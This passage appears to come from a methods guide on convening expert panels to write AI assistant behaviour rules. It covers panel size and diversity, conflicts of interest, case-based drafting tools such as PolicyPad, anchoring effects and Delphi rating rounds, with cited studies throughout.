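With ρ = 0.3, nine experts are worth 9/3.4, or about 2.6, independent ones, and 170 are worth 170/51.7, or about 3.3. At that correlation, no panel can be worth more than 1/0.3 independent experts, which is also about 3.3.

| Experts | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 5.0 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| 170 | 9.5 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

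Nine experts with a correlation of 0.1 are therefore worth more than 170 with a correlation of 0.3. A panel can gain from diversity even when some of its members share a background. Three members from each of three backgrounds, with a correlation of 0.3 within a background and 0.1 across backgrounds, are together worth about 4.1 independent experts.

The formula assumes that all the experts are equally accurate, that the errors of every pair are equally correlated and that the panel takes a simple average. It also assumes that the errors have no constant bias. If every clinician overestimates the danger by the same amount, the average will too. The correlation of 0.3 is an illustration, not a measurement of any real panel, so it would be wrong to say that the 170-odd clinicians behind OpenAI's October 2025 update were equivalent to 3.3 independent experts, especially as they did different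 tasks.

The calculation also applies only to errors about facts. On questions of value, the reason for a varied panel is that a uniform one would leave out some people's values.

Panels are usually small. Fitch and colleagues recommend between seven and 15 members for a panel that will meet, enough for variety but few enough for everyone to speak. They say there is "nothing magical" about nine. Delphi panels don't need to meet, yet the review *Use of Delphi in health sciences research* reports that most have between eight and 20 members, and recommends eight to 23. The upper figure appears to come from *Stability of response characteristics of a Delphi panel* (Akins, Tolson and Cole, 2005), which repeatedly resampled the answers of just 23 similarly trained experts.

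Manyara, Purvis and colleagues (2024), in *Sample size in multistakeholder Delphi surveys*, took first-round ratings from three health-research surveys with 175, 333 and 553 participants, and drew 1,000 random samples at each of many sizes. They counted how often an item's median rating in a sample matched its median in the full survey. The medians matched for 68 per cent of items in samples of 20, 76 per cent in samples of 40 and 81 per cent in samples of 60. Increasing the sample from 80 participants to 160 added only three percentage points.

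Manyara and colleagues suggest 60 to 80 participants for a survey of mixed groups, or 20 to 30 for a single group such as clinicians or patients. Their test measures stability and doesn't show whether the full survey was right, since several hundred people with the same misconception would also give stable answers. A sensible compromise is to survey a few dozen people in each relevant group, then invite about nine with differing answers to discuss the rules they disagree on.

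### Users, patients and colleagues

Users know how the disclosure rule's tenth reminder feels at two in the morning, while clinicians can only guess. A developer might brief the clinicians on users' experience, but similar briefings changed few ratings in *The impact of patient preferences and costs*. In that study, two panels rated treatments for back and neck pain, then heard presentations about what patients prefer and what the treatments cost. Because of the patients' preferences, the members changed 8 of 8,100 ratings for back pain and 162 of 8,184 for neck pain. Perhaps their ratings already suited the patients. Experts may also give little weight to a summary of other people's preferences, in which case a briefing would be a poor substitute for having users on the panel.

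One user among eight clinicians would have little chance of affecting a vote. *Assessment of the appropriateness of the i-CONSENT guidelines recommendations* describes a 14-member panel that rated guidance on informed consent. Five members were patient representatives, and the others included researchers, ethicists, a regulator and two people from the drug industry. The nine-member panel could similarly have six clinicians and three users. The users should include someone who found an assistant helpful during a bad period and someone who gave up on one.

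Relationships between members matter as well. A trainee may vote with the supervisor who will write her reference, whatever she thinks herself. Status can also affect members who have no reporting line between them. *Impact of group structure and process on multidisciplinary evidence-based guideline development* (2002) points to clear status hierarchies between medical and allied professions, so a psychiatrist may carry more weight than a counsellor who has spent longer with suicidal callers. Friends who trained together are likely to share errors, and a close-knit group is more prone to groupthink.

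Fitch and colleagues advise organisers to ask around about candidates and avoid people who are highly domineering or have rigid views on the subject. Avoiding domineering people is good advice, since one of them can silence several other members. Avoiding people with rigid views is riskier when the developer chooses the panel. For example, if the panel has no one like the clinician who has publicly said that assistants should never counsel suicidal people, it will not hear that case properly.

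### Experts with a stake in the rules

The RAND/UCLA manual lists freedom from conflicts of interest among its main criteria for panel membership. An AI panel can rarely meet that standard in full. For example, people already turn to AI assistants for conversations they might otherwise have with a therapist. A therapist on the panel is therefore helping to write rules for a competitor, and the company that makes it is probably paying her.

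Panelists' financial interests can favor different answers. Clinicians have a financial reason to support the disclosure rule, because frequent reminders that the assistant isn't a professional may send people back to professionals. A consultant who hopes for another contract has a reason to accept whatever the company's draft says. The same person may have both interests, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

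Hutchings and Raine found that clinicians who perform a procedure favour it more than those who don't, and that people subject to performance criteria judge those criteria more harshly. By analogy, staff who have to make a model comply with a rule may judge that rule more harshly than outsiders do. But these findings are about professional roles, and they don't show how much a fee or a fear of lost income would change a panellist's vote.

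One reply is that the people most affected also know the most. Surgeons see the patients whom surgery helps, and therapists know what can go wrong in a conversation about suicide. Their higher ratings for their own methods could reflect this knowledge. Excluding everyone who might lose work to an assistant would also leave almost no practising therapists to choose from.

Knowledge alone doesn't explain the pattern well. If practitioners differed from outsiders only in knowing more, they should often find that a procedure is worse than outsiders think and rate it lower. In most of the reviewed studies, they rated it higher. Self-selection may account for some of this, since people tend to enter fields they believe in. Practitioners may also see their successes more often than they see patients who would have recovered anyway. The panel needs practitioners' knowledge, but they don't have to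 be a majority on questions that affect their income.

A developer can separate giving evidence from voting. Clinicians with a direct financial interest, such as shares in the developer or in a rival therapy app, could give evidence and comment on drafts without voting. Practising therapists could vote alongside members whose income doesn't depend on therapy. The facilitator can then count the votes with and without the therapists, and should tell readers if the result changes.

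A panel without financial ties can still lack variety. *Initial specialist validation of clinical decision support recommendations* describes a panel that judged advice from a machine-learning tool for testing cognition. The five members had no conflicts of interest related to the tool, but all were cognitive or behavioural neurologists with academic affiliations.

### A recruitment procedure

*Evaluating the Quality of Colorectal Cancer Care* describes how organisers recruited a German panel on bowel-cancer care. They advertised through medical societies and online, and received 77 applications. They selected members using criteria they had set in advance, drew lots between equally qualified candidates, and required written declarations of interest. Two patient representatives joined the panel. No radiation oncologist applied, so the organisers had a professional society nominate one as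 an adviser.

An open call still recruits only people with time to answer it. Carpenter and colleagues invited clinicians to join groups that would meet, and 5.8 per cent of the general practitioners and 15.5 per cent of the mental-health professionals took part in the first round. Kothari, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *When the Domain Expert Has No Time*, describe a related problem at a hospital for underserved patients, where developers building a language-model tool needed the local knowledge of social workers who had little time. Panels that meet on weekday afternoons for a token fee will tend to lose busy experts like these.

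For an AI specification, the procedure could run as follows:

1. List the decisions the panel will make and the kinds of knowledge each requires, including experience as a user.
2. Fix the number of seats for each profession, school of thought, country and user group before looking at names.
3. Advertise openly and ask several societies and user organisations for nominations, including at least one that is critical of the product.
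4. Collect declarations covering employers, fees, shares, rival products, and personal or reporting relationships with other candidates and the developer's staff.
5. Remove candidates with disqualifying conflicts, then draw lots among the qualified candidates for each seat.
6. Pay every member the same fee, agreed in advance and owed however they vote, and cover the cost of missed work.
7. Keep a reserve for each seat, so that a late withdrawal doesn't remove the only member with a particular background.

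Someone outside the product team should run the draw. This will stop the developer from picking only the people it expects to agree, though it won't make the panel representative of all users.

The developer should then publish each member's profession, approach to treatment, years of practice, country, type of employer and relevant interests. It should also publish the fee, how many people were invited and how many accepted for each type of seat, and who left before the vote. Members who work with suicidal people may have good reason to keep their names private. In that case the developer can publish these facts for the panel as a whole and let an independent reviewer check the individual declarations.

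## Drafting rules from cases without fixing the answer in advance

Once a panel is chosen, someone has to write the rules it will vote on. The nine clinicians voted on whether the assistant must give its disclaimer in every reply. They could not say that a permanent notice on the screen would work as well, or that the panel should work on crisis referrals instead of disclaimers. Whoever wrote the proposed rule had settled those questions before the vote. A panel that starts from cases can look at what goes wrong in particular conversations before anyone proposes a solution.

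### From a case to a rule

The panel chooses some cases, notes what matters in each, drafts a rule, tries it on a test model and revises it if the replies are bad. It then repeats the process, often with new cases prompted by the last round.

A few real questions can supply many cases. In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) began with questions posted online, mostly on Reddit. One concerned a mobile game company that sold its users' data, ran advertisements and wanted a legal strategy. Lawyers listed what their answer would depend on, such as whether children played the game and whether the advertisers collected data too. The researchers called these considerations dimensions and had GPT-4 rewrite the question, changing one dimension at a time. In one version the advertisers collect no data, in another they collect it but don't share it, and in a third they share it with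 the company. Since little else changes, a lawyer who wants a different answer to the third version is probably reacting to the sharing.

The clinicians could do the same with the man who has lost his job. In the first version, he has just started writing. In the second, he has been writing for an hour. In the third, he has been writing for an hour and thanks the assistant for being a better therapist than his last one. If most members want the disclaimer in the first and third versions but not the second, they have arrived at most of the narrower rule that opponents of the disclosure rule wanted, without having to argue for or against "every reply".

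To turn such notes into a rule, the drafter has to name the features that matter. *AI Policy Projector* (Lam, Hohman and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool in which the drafter groups similar cases under a concept, such as "violence", and then writes an if-then rule about it. The clinicians' rule might read: "If the user is in distress and treats the assistant as a therapist, then the assistant says that it is an AI." This form makes it obvious that the panel still has to define "treats the assistant as a therapist".

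The test model shows whether the rule's wording produces the behavior the panel intended. Suppose the man writes "you're the only one who gets me", and the model doesn't repeat the disclaimer. Half the panel may think it should have. The panel can add the remark to the rule as an example, or decide that feeling understood is different from being confused about who is listening. The facilitator should keep some cases out of the drafting, because a rule that members have adjusted to fit five conversations may fail on a sixth. Running each case several times also helps, since a model's reply can change between runs.

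### The workshops with lawyers

The fullest trial of case-based drafting with professionals took place in August 2023, as part of the University of Washington project Case Law for AI Policy. For *(A)I Am Not a Lawyer, But…*, Cheong, Xia and colleagues (2024) held small online workshops with 20 legal experts, including practising attorneys, law professors and students. Each workshop used 20 cases chosen at random from a set of 33, which came from Reddit's legal-advice forum and from an attorney on the team. The experts also saw seven ways a chatbot might respond, ranging from a content warning or a flat refusal to recommending a course of action.

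Each expert spent 10 to 15 minutes alone with a few cases, choosing a response or writing a new one and noting why. The group then discussed the choices for about half an hour. The researchers drew 25 dimensions from the notes and transcripts and sorted them into four categories: the user, the question, the abilities of the AI and the effects on other people.

Some of these would be hard to think of without a case. The lawyers observed that a client can act on legal advice immediately, by sacking an employee or filing a complaint, whereas medical treatment usually has to go through another professional. They also noted that a user who admits a crime to a chatbot has no attorney-client privilege, so a court could obtain the conversation. *To Advise or Not to Advise?*, an earlier University of Washington summary of the workshops, gives one expert's example of a person charged with drink-driving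 who has DACA status, a US protection from deportation for some people who arrived as children. That status could change the whole approach to a plea bargain, but a chatbot would be unlikely to ask about it.

The experts agreed much less about what the chatbot should do, and Cheong and colleagues describe the result as "limited consensus". Most of their choices fell in the middle of the range, where the chatbot gives information or helps the user work through the question. Nobody chose the content warning and few chose recommending actions. Some opposed any use of AI for legal questions.

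The disagreement may have been harder to measure than this summary suggests. Nineteen of the experts worked on two cases each and one worked on four, for a total of 42 judgements on as many as 33 cases. Few experts can have judged the same case. If one lawyer wanted a refusal and another wanted detailed help, they may have disagreed about chatbots or just picked different cases. To find out whether its members agree, a panel has to give them at least some of the same cases.

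Later accounts can also make the agreement sound stronger than it was. In their PolicyPad paper, Feng and colleagues write that the lawyers in these workshops unanimously agreed that AI should not recommend actions. But in their appendix, Cheong and colleagues score each expert by the most generous response that expert accepted, with recommending actions scored as 6. Two experts averaged 6, so both must have accepted recommended actions in every case they examined.

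Chatbots now answer legal questions that most of the lawyers thought they should refuse. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026) tested 23 models released since 2023 and argues that developers have reconfigured the newer ones to refuse less. Attorneys who reviewed a sample of the conversations found that the chatbots failed to draw out relevant facts, which was one of the lawyers' main worries in 2023. The list of dimensions has therefore lasted better than the preferences about refusing, probably because the facts a legal answer depends on change more slowly than the models do.

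### Starting from cases or from principles

A panel could instead begin with a principle, such as "be honest about being an AI", and work down to particular replies. Principles are short, cover unforeseen situations and are easy for the public to debate. But people can easily accept the same principle without agreeing on much. All nine clinicians would accept the honesty principle, then disagree about whether a chatbot should give a tenth disclaimer in an hour. The lawyers produced a similar principle, "Don't Pretend to Be Human", which doesn't settle how often a chatbot should say it is an AI.

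The argument for drafting rules from cases comes from the common law, in which judges decide individual disputes and general rules emerge from their decisions. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal article whose author has begun working with the Washington team, sets out the argument that people can agree on particular cases even when they can't agree on a broad principle or what it means. Two clinicians may both reject the disclaimer in the reply to the man who can't see the point of tomorrow, one because it delays mention of the crisis line and the other because it sounds cold. They can agree on the reply without resolving that difference.

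The two clinicians will need to resolve their disagreement soon afterwards, though. With a calmer user, there is no crisis line for the disclaimer to delay, so the first clinician may accept it while the second still objects. This is why the panel should record reasons along with verdicts. As Lam and colleagues point out, a system that relies on precedents also has to use an algorithm to decide which old case a new conversation resembles, just as a model that follows a principle about "medical questions" has to infer what counts as one.

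There is little direct evidence on which approach works better. Cheong and colleagues argue that their workshops gave more detailed and practical insights than high-level principles or surveys without context, but they ran no workshop that started from principles. They compared their results with other people's earlier work, on other subjects and with other experts. The University of Washington project page leaves open whether concrete cases help people agree faster or make them lose sight of the bigger picture, and it presents cases as a supplement to principles.

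Most panels should probably start with cases, write the principle that seems to explain the verdicts, and then look for a new case in which that principle gives the wrong answer. Even without experimental evidence, one reason to start with cases is that a clinician who has never thought about AI policy knows a great deal about what to say to a frightened man.

### The PolicyPad experiment

Feng and colleagues built PolicyPad, a drafting tool, to supply the test model that the 2024 OpenAI workshops had mostly lacked. They tried it with 22 experts, 10 from mental health and 12 from law, in eight groups of two to four.

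In a 90-minute session, each group drafted for 25 minutes with PolicyPad and 25 minutes with a simpler baseline tool. One draft covered the assistant's tone and the other its guardrails, meaning firm limits on its behaviour. The researchers varied which tool groups used for each draft and which tool they used first.

Both tools gave the group a shared document and a test model that followed it. PolicyPad also put sample conversations into the document, where members could open one together and rewrite the model's reply. Another model then compared the rewrite with the original and suggested a rule that would produce replies more like the rewrite. PolicyPad displayed a short list of standards for a good policy, called heuristics, and flagged any that the draft seemed to miss. Groups using the baseline tool could ask for a separate document containing the users' opening messages.

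The researchers judged 40 of the roughly 77 statements that groups wrote with PolicyPad to be novel (51.9 per cent), compared with 10 of roughly 55 written with the baseline tool (18.2 per cent). Experts from other groups in the same field then rated the drafts on whether they covered important considerations and whether the raters agreed with them. The typical score on both questions was 4 out of 5 for both tools, with no significant difference between the tools on either question (p = 0.65 and 0.74).

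Many of the novel statements were more specific than the rules developers had published. One group of lawyers wanted the model to answer "what can I do" questions and refer "what should I do" questions to a lawyer. Another wanted it to learn the user's jurisdiction before giving a full answer. Two mental-health groups wanted the model to assess risk more thoroughly before engaging deeply with the user.

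A statement counted as novel if it was absent from OpenAI's Model Spec, Claude's constitution and the principles from the earlier legal workshops. GPT-4.1 screened every statement three times, using a different definition of novelty each time. Two members of the research team then judged the statements it had labelled novel all three times. Their initial agreement, the kappa of 0.41 mentioned earlier, is modest given that the main result depends on these judgements. They discussed their disagreements and counted the two statements they could not settle as not novel.

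This procedure probably missed some novel statements, since no person reviewed GPT-4.1's rejections. It may have missed fewer of those from PolicyPad, because a language model may rate detailed statements as more novel than plain ones, and PolicyPad's own suggestions grew out of particular conversations. That would skew the comparison between the two tools. The two judges also belonged to the team that built PolicyPad, and the description of the procedure doesn't mention hiding the source of each statement from them.

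Other features of the experiment could have favoured PolicyPad. Groups had a 15-minute introduction to it but only five minutes with the baseline, and five of the ten mental-health experts had helped develop the tool in earlier workshops. These advantages seem unlikely to explain the whole fourfold difference in novel statements, but they may explain some of it. The experiment also can't separate the effects of the sample conversations, the standards and the machine-written suggestions, because groups had either all of them or none.

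A novel rule is not necessarily a good one. The ratings by other experts come closer to measuring quality, and they showed no advantage for either tool, although eight groups are too few to rule out a moderate one. These results support using a tool like PolicyPad to generate more unusual ideas in 25 minutes, but they give no reason to think the resulting policy is better.

### How anchors work

In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated anchoring with a wheel of fortune. People watched the wheel stop at a number, said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 per cent among those who saw 10 and 45 per cent among those who saw 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

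Professionals are susceptible too. In *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate* (1987), Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale sent estate agents round a house in Arizona with information packs that gave different asking prices. Agents who saw $65,900 valued the house at $67,811 on average, and those who saw $83,900 valued it at $75,190. An asking price carries some information, so part of this effect may have been reasonable. But in *Playing Dice with Criminal Sentences* (2006), Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack found a similar effect with dice, which carry no information about the right sentence. They had German legal professionals roll loaded dice before sentencing an imaginary shoplifter. Those whose dice came to 3 gave an average of 5.3 months, and those whose dice came to 9 gave 7.8.

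The basic anchoring effect replicates well. Richard Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated four anchoring questions with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples, and all four effects were larger than in the original study. Piotr Bystranowski and colleagues (2021) pooled 29 studies of legal judgements and also found anchoring. The dice experiment was small, so the direction of its effect is more reliable than its exact figures. David Shanks and colleagues (2020) failed to replicate a different claim, that numbers which merely happen to be in view shift people's estimates. Anchors seem to work when people consider them, as a panel must when it discusses a draft.

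Draft rules are text, however, and there is less evidence on text and designs than on numbers. In *Design Fixation* (1991), David Jansson and Steven Smith gave designers a problem with or without an example solution. Those who saw the example tended to copy its features, including faults that the instructions had told them to avoid. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) had 1,506 people write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set to favour one side. They wrote more in favour of that side and moved towards it in a later survey. In both experiments, people built on words or designs that someone else had supplied, though neither involved experts drafting rules for an AI system.

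### Anchors in a drafting session

Starter text is the most obvious anchor. If the clinicians' document opens with "In every reply", they will probably spend the hour discussing exceptions to it. A list of possible answers can have the same effect. The lawyers in 2023 saw their seven responses, with examples, before they began working privately, and most ended up near the middle. They may have thought the middle was right, or they may have chosen it because it seemed safe between a refusal at one end and full legal advice at the other. If they chose it for safety, a different list would have changed their answers.

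The choice of cases influences the rules more subtly. If all five sample conversations involve a suicidal user, the panel will write a rule for emergencies, and the developer may then apply it to someone upset about an exam. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that a different set of conversations could have changed what their groups wrote.

In the PolicyPad sessions, groups left the starter heuristics unchanged at first, and they accepted every rule the tool suggested. One participant said she had accepted suggestions that weren't quite right because they gave the group ideas for other rules. Another group drafted slowly at first and sped up once the suggestions appeared. All of this is consistent with the supplied text having anchored the groups.

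It is also what one would expect if the text was good. Two of the three starter heuristics asked for clear, precise writing and a stated scope, which few people would oppose. Some groups later added standards of their own, and some lawyers challenged the third heuristic, on drawing from professional practice, so the starter text did not stop them thinking. The suggestions came from members' own edits to a reply, so members who accepted them were partly agreeing with themselves. With only 25 minutes to work, it is sensible to accept a decent sentence and fix it later. To show anchoring, the researchers would have had to give groups different starter texts or suggestions and check whether the final drafts differed in the same ways.

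### Keeping the draft open

The simplest remedy is to have members write down their own answers before they read a draft. Each clinician gets the cases, a blank page and ten minutes to say what the assistant should do and why. In *Who Goes First?*, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) tested this order on 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays with help from an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer before they saw the tool's finding were less likely to agree with it. This held whether the tool was right or wrong, so writing first can make people stubborn as well as independent. A panel should still have members write first, because they can reconsider a private note during discussion, but once they have read the draft they can't recover the view they would have formed without it.

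When the panel does need a starting text, the facilitator can bring two rival drafts. One might require a disclaimer in every reply, and the other might forbid it unless the user asks. In *Parallel Prototyping Leads to Better Design Results*, Steven Dow and colleagues (2010) found that novices who made several web advertisements before getting feedback produced more varied and more successful ones than novices who improved one advertisement at a time. This is encouraging, though rules have no measure of success like an advertisement's click rate. *What Scores Miss* describes a drafting aid for judges. Its designers likewise plan to show several passages from past judgments, so that judges don't anchor on a single machine suggestion, but they have yet to run the user study.

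Two drafts can still share an assumption. Both drafts here are about when to give a disclaimer, so a member who thinks the real problem is slow referral to a crisis line has no draft to support. Two extreme drafts may also push the panel towards a midpoint between them. Asking each member to write down what is wrong with both drafts should help. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) asked car mechanics and dealers to value a used car after hearing a price, and the price had less influence on those who first had to say why it might be wrong.

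The order in which experts read cases can also affect the rules they write. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2012) showed moral dilemmas to professional philosophers in different orders. The order affected the philosophers' verdicts about as much as other people's, and it also affected which general principles they endorsed afterwards. If every clinician reads the case of the suicidal user first, the panel may write a stricter rule than it would have written after starting with the exam case. Giving each member a different order won't remove the effect on any one of them, but it stops all nine from leaning the same way. This has to be done while members work privately, because a group around one screen sees the cases in the same order.

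Nobody seems to have tested whether a panel writes better rules when several parties choose its cases. It may help because people notice different problems. When 12 AI safety experts used the tool by Lam and colleagues, each wrote a different set of concepts and rules. For the disclosure rule, the developer could draw some conversations at random from its logs, with users' privacy protected, and the clinicians, the users on the panel and an outside critic could each add a few. The random ones matter because the other contributors will tend to pick conversations that support their own views.

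A drafting tool can make its suggestions after the members have written their own versions, offering two alternatives and a clear way to reject both. The facilitator should record which sentences began as suggestions and how often members changed or refused them. If members refuse no suggestions in an afternoon, the tool may be excellent, or they may have stopped reading closely.

If a rule matters enough, the developer can test for anchoring by giving half of a panel the "every reply" draft and the other half a blank page, with the same cases and the same amount of time. If both halves end up with a disclaimer at the start and a reminder when the user seems confused, the starter text probably made little difference. If only the first half wants the disclaimer in every reply, the panel should discuss the rule again before voting on it.

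## Collecting private judgements in rounds

If the nine clinicians discuss the disclosure rule before anyone records an opinion, the facilitator cannot find out what each of them thought beforehand. A quiet member who has just heard two colleagues defend the rule may rate it 7 out of 9, and nobody will know whether she would have given it a 3 before the discussion. The Delphi method avoids this problem by having members give their first ratings before they hear from one another.

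### Origins at RAND

The RAND Corporation, a research organisation that then worked largely for the US Air Force, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs* describes an early exercise in which Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey asked seven experts how many Hiroshima-sized bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. The first anonymous answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, and after further questionnaires the range narrowed to 167 to 360. The report stayed secret for ten years. Dalkey and Helmer (1963) then described the experiment in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, which Khodyakov (2023) lists as the first journal article on Delphi.

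The experts' highest estimate was at first 100 times the lowest, but by the end it was only about twice the lowest. Nobody ever learned the right answer, so we can't tell whether the experts had become more accurate or just more alike. The same doubt arises whenever a panel's ratings of a rule converge.

### How the rounds work

*Expert Opinions in Forecasting* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) describes a classical version with an open first round, in which the facilitator asks members what matters about a subject instead of giving them statements to rate. The clinicians might read the case of the man who has lost his job and say what, if anything, the assistant should tell him about itself. One of them could then propose the permanent notice on the screen, which the vote on the disclosure rule left out. The facilitator merges the answers into a single questionnaire. The open round stops the organiser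 from deciding alone what the panel may consider. Most organisers skip it to simplify the work, and Rowe and Wright found that researchers had paid little attention to its value.

Members next rate each statement privately. A counsellor who doesn't know that a famous psychiatrist rated a statement 9 can't defer to him, and she can disagree with the majority without doing so face to face.

The facilitator then sends the experts a summary, usually the median and the quartiles, which mark off the middle half of the answers. The summary covers everyone's opinions, whereas in a discussion most of the opinions come from the most talkative members. The summary also leaves out what Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, called noise, meaning talk that serves the interests of the group or its members but doesn't help solve the problem.

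Each member sees the summary beside her own rating and rates the statement again. The second rating is also private, so she can move from 9 to 4 without anyone seeing her back down. Helmer-Hirschberg (1967), in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*, described a series of four questionnaires in which the facilitator invited members whose answers fell outside the middle half to defend or reconsider them. The group's final answer is the median or mean of the last round, so it doesn't depend on a chairperson's impression of what the group thinks.

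Rowe and Wright advise stopping when the answers are stable, usually after three structured rounds. Stable answers can still be far apart. If three clinicians stay near 2 and four stay near 9 for two rounds running, the facilitator should stop, because more rounds would only tire them. The evidence for choosing three rounds is thin. In one experiment that Rowe and Wright cite, quality improved up to the fourth round, and in another, accuracy improved up to the third and then fell. A panel can at least set its own stopping rule beforehand, such as stopping after the third rating, or earlier if no more than one of the nine members has moved by more than a point.

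### The first ratings of the disclosure rule

The nine clinicians rate the rule privately from 1 to 9, where 9 means strongly in favour. Their ratings are 2, 2, 3, 5, 6, 8, 8, 9 and 9, with a median of 6.

Suppose the facilitator sends back only the median, which is 6. Members who gave a 2 or a 9 learn how far they are from the middle of the group, but they may also assume that most of their colleagues mildly approve, although only one person chose 6. If they all move towards the median, the second ratings might be 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 7, 7 and 8. The median is still 6 and the panel looks much more united, although nobody has heard an argument.

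The facilitator could instead send every rating with its reason, leaving out the names:

| Rating | Reason |
|---|---|
| 2 | Someone in crisis will feel that the assistant is turning him away. |
| 2 | By the tenth time nobody reads it. |
| 3 | It pushes the crisis line further down the reply. |
| 5 | Yes for a suicidal user, no for someone upset about an exam. |
| 6 | Probably harmless, and easy to check. |
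| 8 | People forget within an hour what they are talking to. |
| 8 | I don't trust the model to judge when a reminder is needed. |
| 9 | My professional body would expect it. |
| 9 | People have a right to be told every time. |

Members can now see that they are split, with three against the rule and four strongly for it, and that the two who gave a 2 based their scores on different predictions. A trial with users could test both predictions, but not the last reason in the table, which is about rights. The member who gave a 5 is strongly for the rule in one kind of case and against it in another, so the facilitator should probably divide the rule in two before the next round.

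Under the classical procedure, he would not have had to explain his rating. The middle half of these ratings runs from 3 to 8, so only the members who gave 2 or 9 would have had to write anything. This also makes dissent more work than agreement, since a busy clinician can avoid writing an explanation by moving her rating into that range. Rowe and Wright tentatively recommend collecting reasons from everyone, because people with similar answers may have reached them for different reasons.

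A summary can also hide a split between professions. *The COMET Handbook* (Williamson, Altman and colleagues, 2017), a guide to choosing which outcomes medical trials should measure, points out that pooled feedback conceals differences between groups and that the result then depends on how many people are in each group. If the three low ratings came from the only clinicians who work on crisis lines, the others would want to know. But in a panel of nine, a label such as "crisis worker" may identify who wrote a comment, so group labels work better in a survey of several dozen people.

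### Accuracy

Dalkey tested the method in ten experiments with 14 groups of 11 to 30 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. The groups gave about 13,000 answers to some 350 factual questions of the kind found in an almanac. More often than not, face-to-face discussion made a group's estimate less accurate and anonymous feedback made it more accurate.

Rowe and Wright's later review also favours Delphi. Delphi was more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, less accurate in one and equally accurate in one. Compared with the plain average of judgements from people who had never interacted, it was more accurate in 12 studies, less accurate in two and equally accurate in two. These tallies don't show how large the differences were. Rowe and Wright describe the advantage over ordinary groups as substantial and that over plain averages as more modest.

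RAND itself published a much harsher judgement, Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974), which concluded that conventional Delphi was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and that more rigorous questionnaires should replace it except for informal use. Later studies only partly address his criticisms. Rowe and Wright concede that most experimenters used students and simplified procedures, so a harsh reader could say that they tested several different techniques under the name Delphi.

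How much the rounds improve accuracy may also depend on expertise. In one study in the review, computing staff and naval personnel became more accurate over the rounds on questions from their own fields and less accurate on other questions. The clinicians know distress better than they know chatbots, so their second ratings could be better than their first on the half of the disclosure rule about distress and worse on the half about chatbots.

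All these experiments used questions with right answers, so they can't show that a second round improves a panel's judgement about whether people have a right to constant reminders.

### Numbers or reasons

Some experimenters compared Delphi groups with people who answered again without seeing anyone else's answers. The feedback given to the Delphi groups either made no useful difference or did harm. Rowe and Wright blame the quality of the feedback, which usually consisted of medians or means with no arguments.

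They had tested this explanation in 1996. One group of forecasters received no feedback between rounds, another received averages and a third received reasons without averages. Those who received reasons changed their forecasts least, but their changes tended to be towards the truth, and their accuracy improved most. The larger changes in the other two groups showed no such tendency.

Numbers may still help a group agree. *Three nested randomized controlled trials of peer-only or multiple stakeholder group feedback* (Brookes, Macefield and colleagues, 2016) cites an experiment by Meijering and Tobi that compared reasons alone with reasons plus summary statistics. People changed their opinions to about the same extent in both conditions, but those who saw only reasons agreed less. Reasons are more useful than statistics for a behaviour specification, even though a facilitator whose job is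 to produce agreement would be tempted to send the statistics. Whoever drafts the next version can use "yes for a suicidal user, no for an exam" but can do very little with a median of 6.

### Whose answers members see

The best randomised evidence from health care is about whose ratings to show participants between rounds. Brookes and colleagues worked with patients and health professionals in three Delphi surveys, on bowel-cancer surgery, breast reconstruction and surgery for oesophageal cancer. In two of the surveys, participants chose outcomes for trials to measure, and in the third they chose information to give patients before surgery. After the first round, half the participants saw only the scores of their own group, patients or professionals, and the other half saw both groups' scores, shown separately.

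| Survey | Agreement after seeing own group only | Agreement after seeing both groups |
|---|---|---|
| Bowel cancer | 65% | 74% |
| Breast reconstruction | 82% | 94% |
| Oesophageal cancer | 65% | 78% |

The percentages show how often patients and professionals made the same decision to keep or drop an item. Seeing both groups' scores brought the two groups closer to agreement in all three surveys. It didn't make people change their scores more often or by larger amounts, so the direction of the changes must have differed.

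On one item, passing blood, patients with bowel cancer first gave an average rating of 7 and professionals gave 5. In the next round, 79 per cent of the patients who had seen only other patients' scores called it essential, against 55 per cent of those who had also seen the professionals' scores. The professionals may have known that the symptom mattered less than patients feared, or the patients may have deferred to people with medical degrees about something only the patients had experienced. The scores on this item fit both explanations, but neither fits the result for another item, the number of lymph nodes that surgeons removed. Patients who saw the professionals' higher score for that item became less likely to call it essential.

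In *A randomised trial comparing three Delphi feedback strategies* (2018), MacLennan, Kirkham and colleagues ran a similar trial with 118 patients and 56 professionals, who rated 79 outcomes for prostate cancer. They added a third kind of feedback that pooled both groups' scores. Agreement ended at 92 per cent for own-group feedback, 90 per cent for separate feedback and 84 or 87 per cent for pooled feedback (the paper gives both figures). It had been almost as high before any feedback, so there was little room for improvement. The result is compatible with that of Brookes and colleagues, and it suggests that a facilitator should check how far apart the groups are before considering the feedback format.

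Adding a list of the top-rated items to the feedback between rounds seems to have little effect on experts' ratings. Chalmers, Coulman and colleagues (2026), in *Optimising the Delphi survey method during core set development*, asked specialists in obesity surgery to choose the most important of 97 items for a patient registry. Everyone saw median scores after the first round, and about half also saw the five top-rated items in each section. The share of people who rated those items as critical rose by an average of 3.2 percentage points among those who saw the list and 2.3 points among those who didn't.

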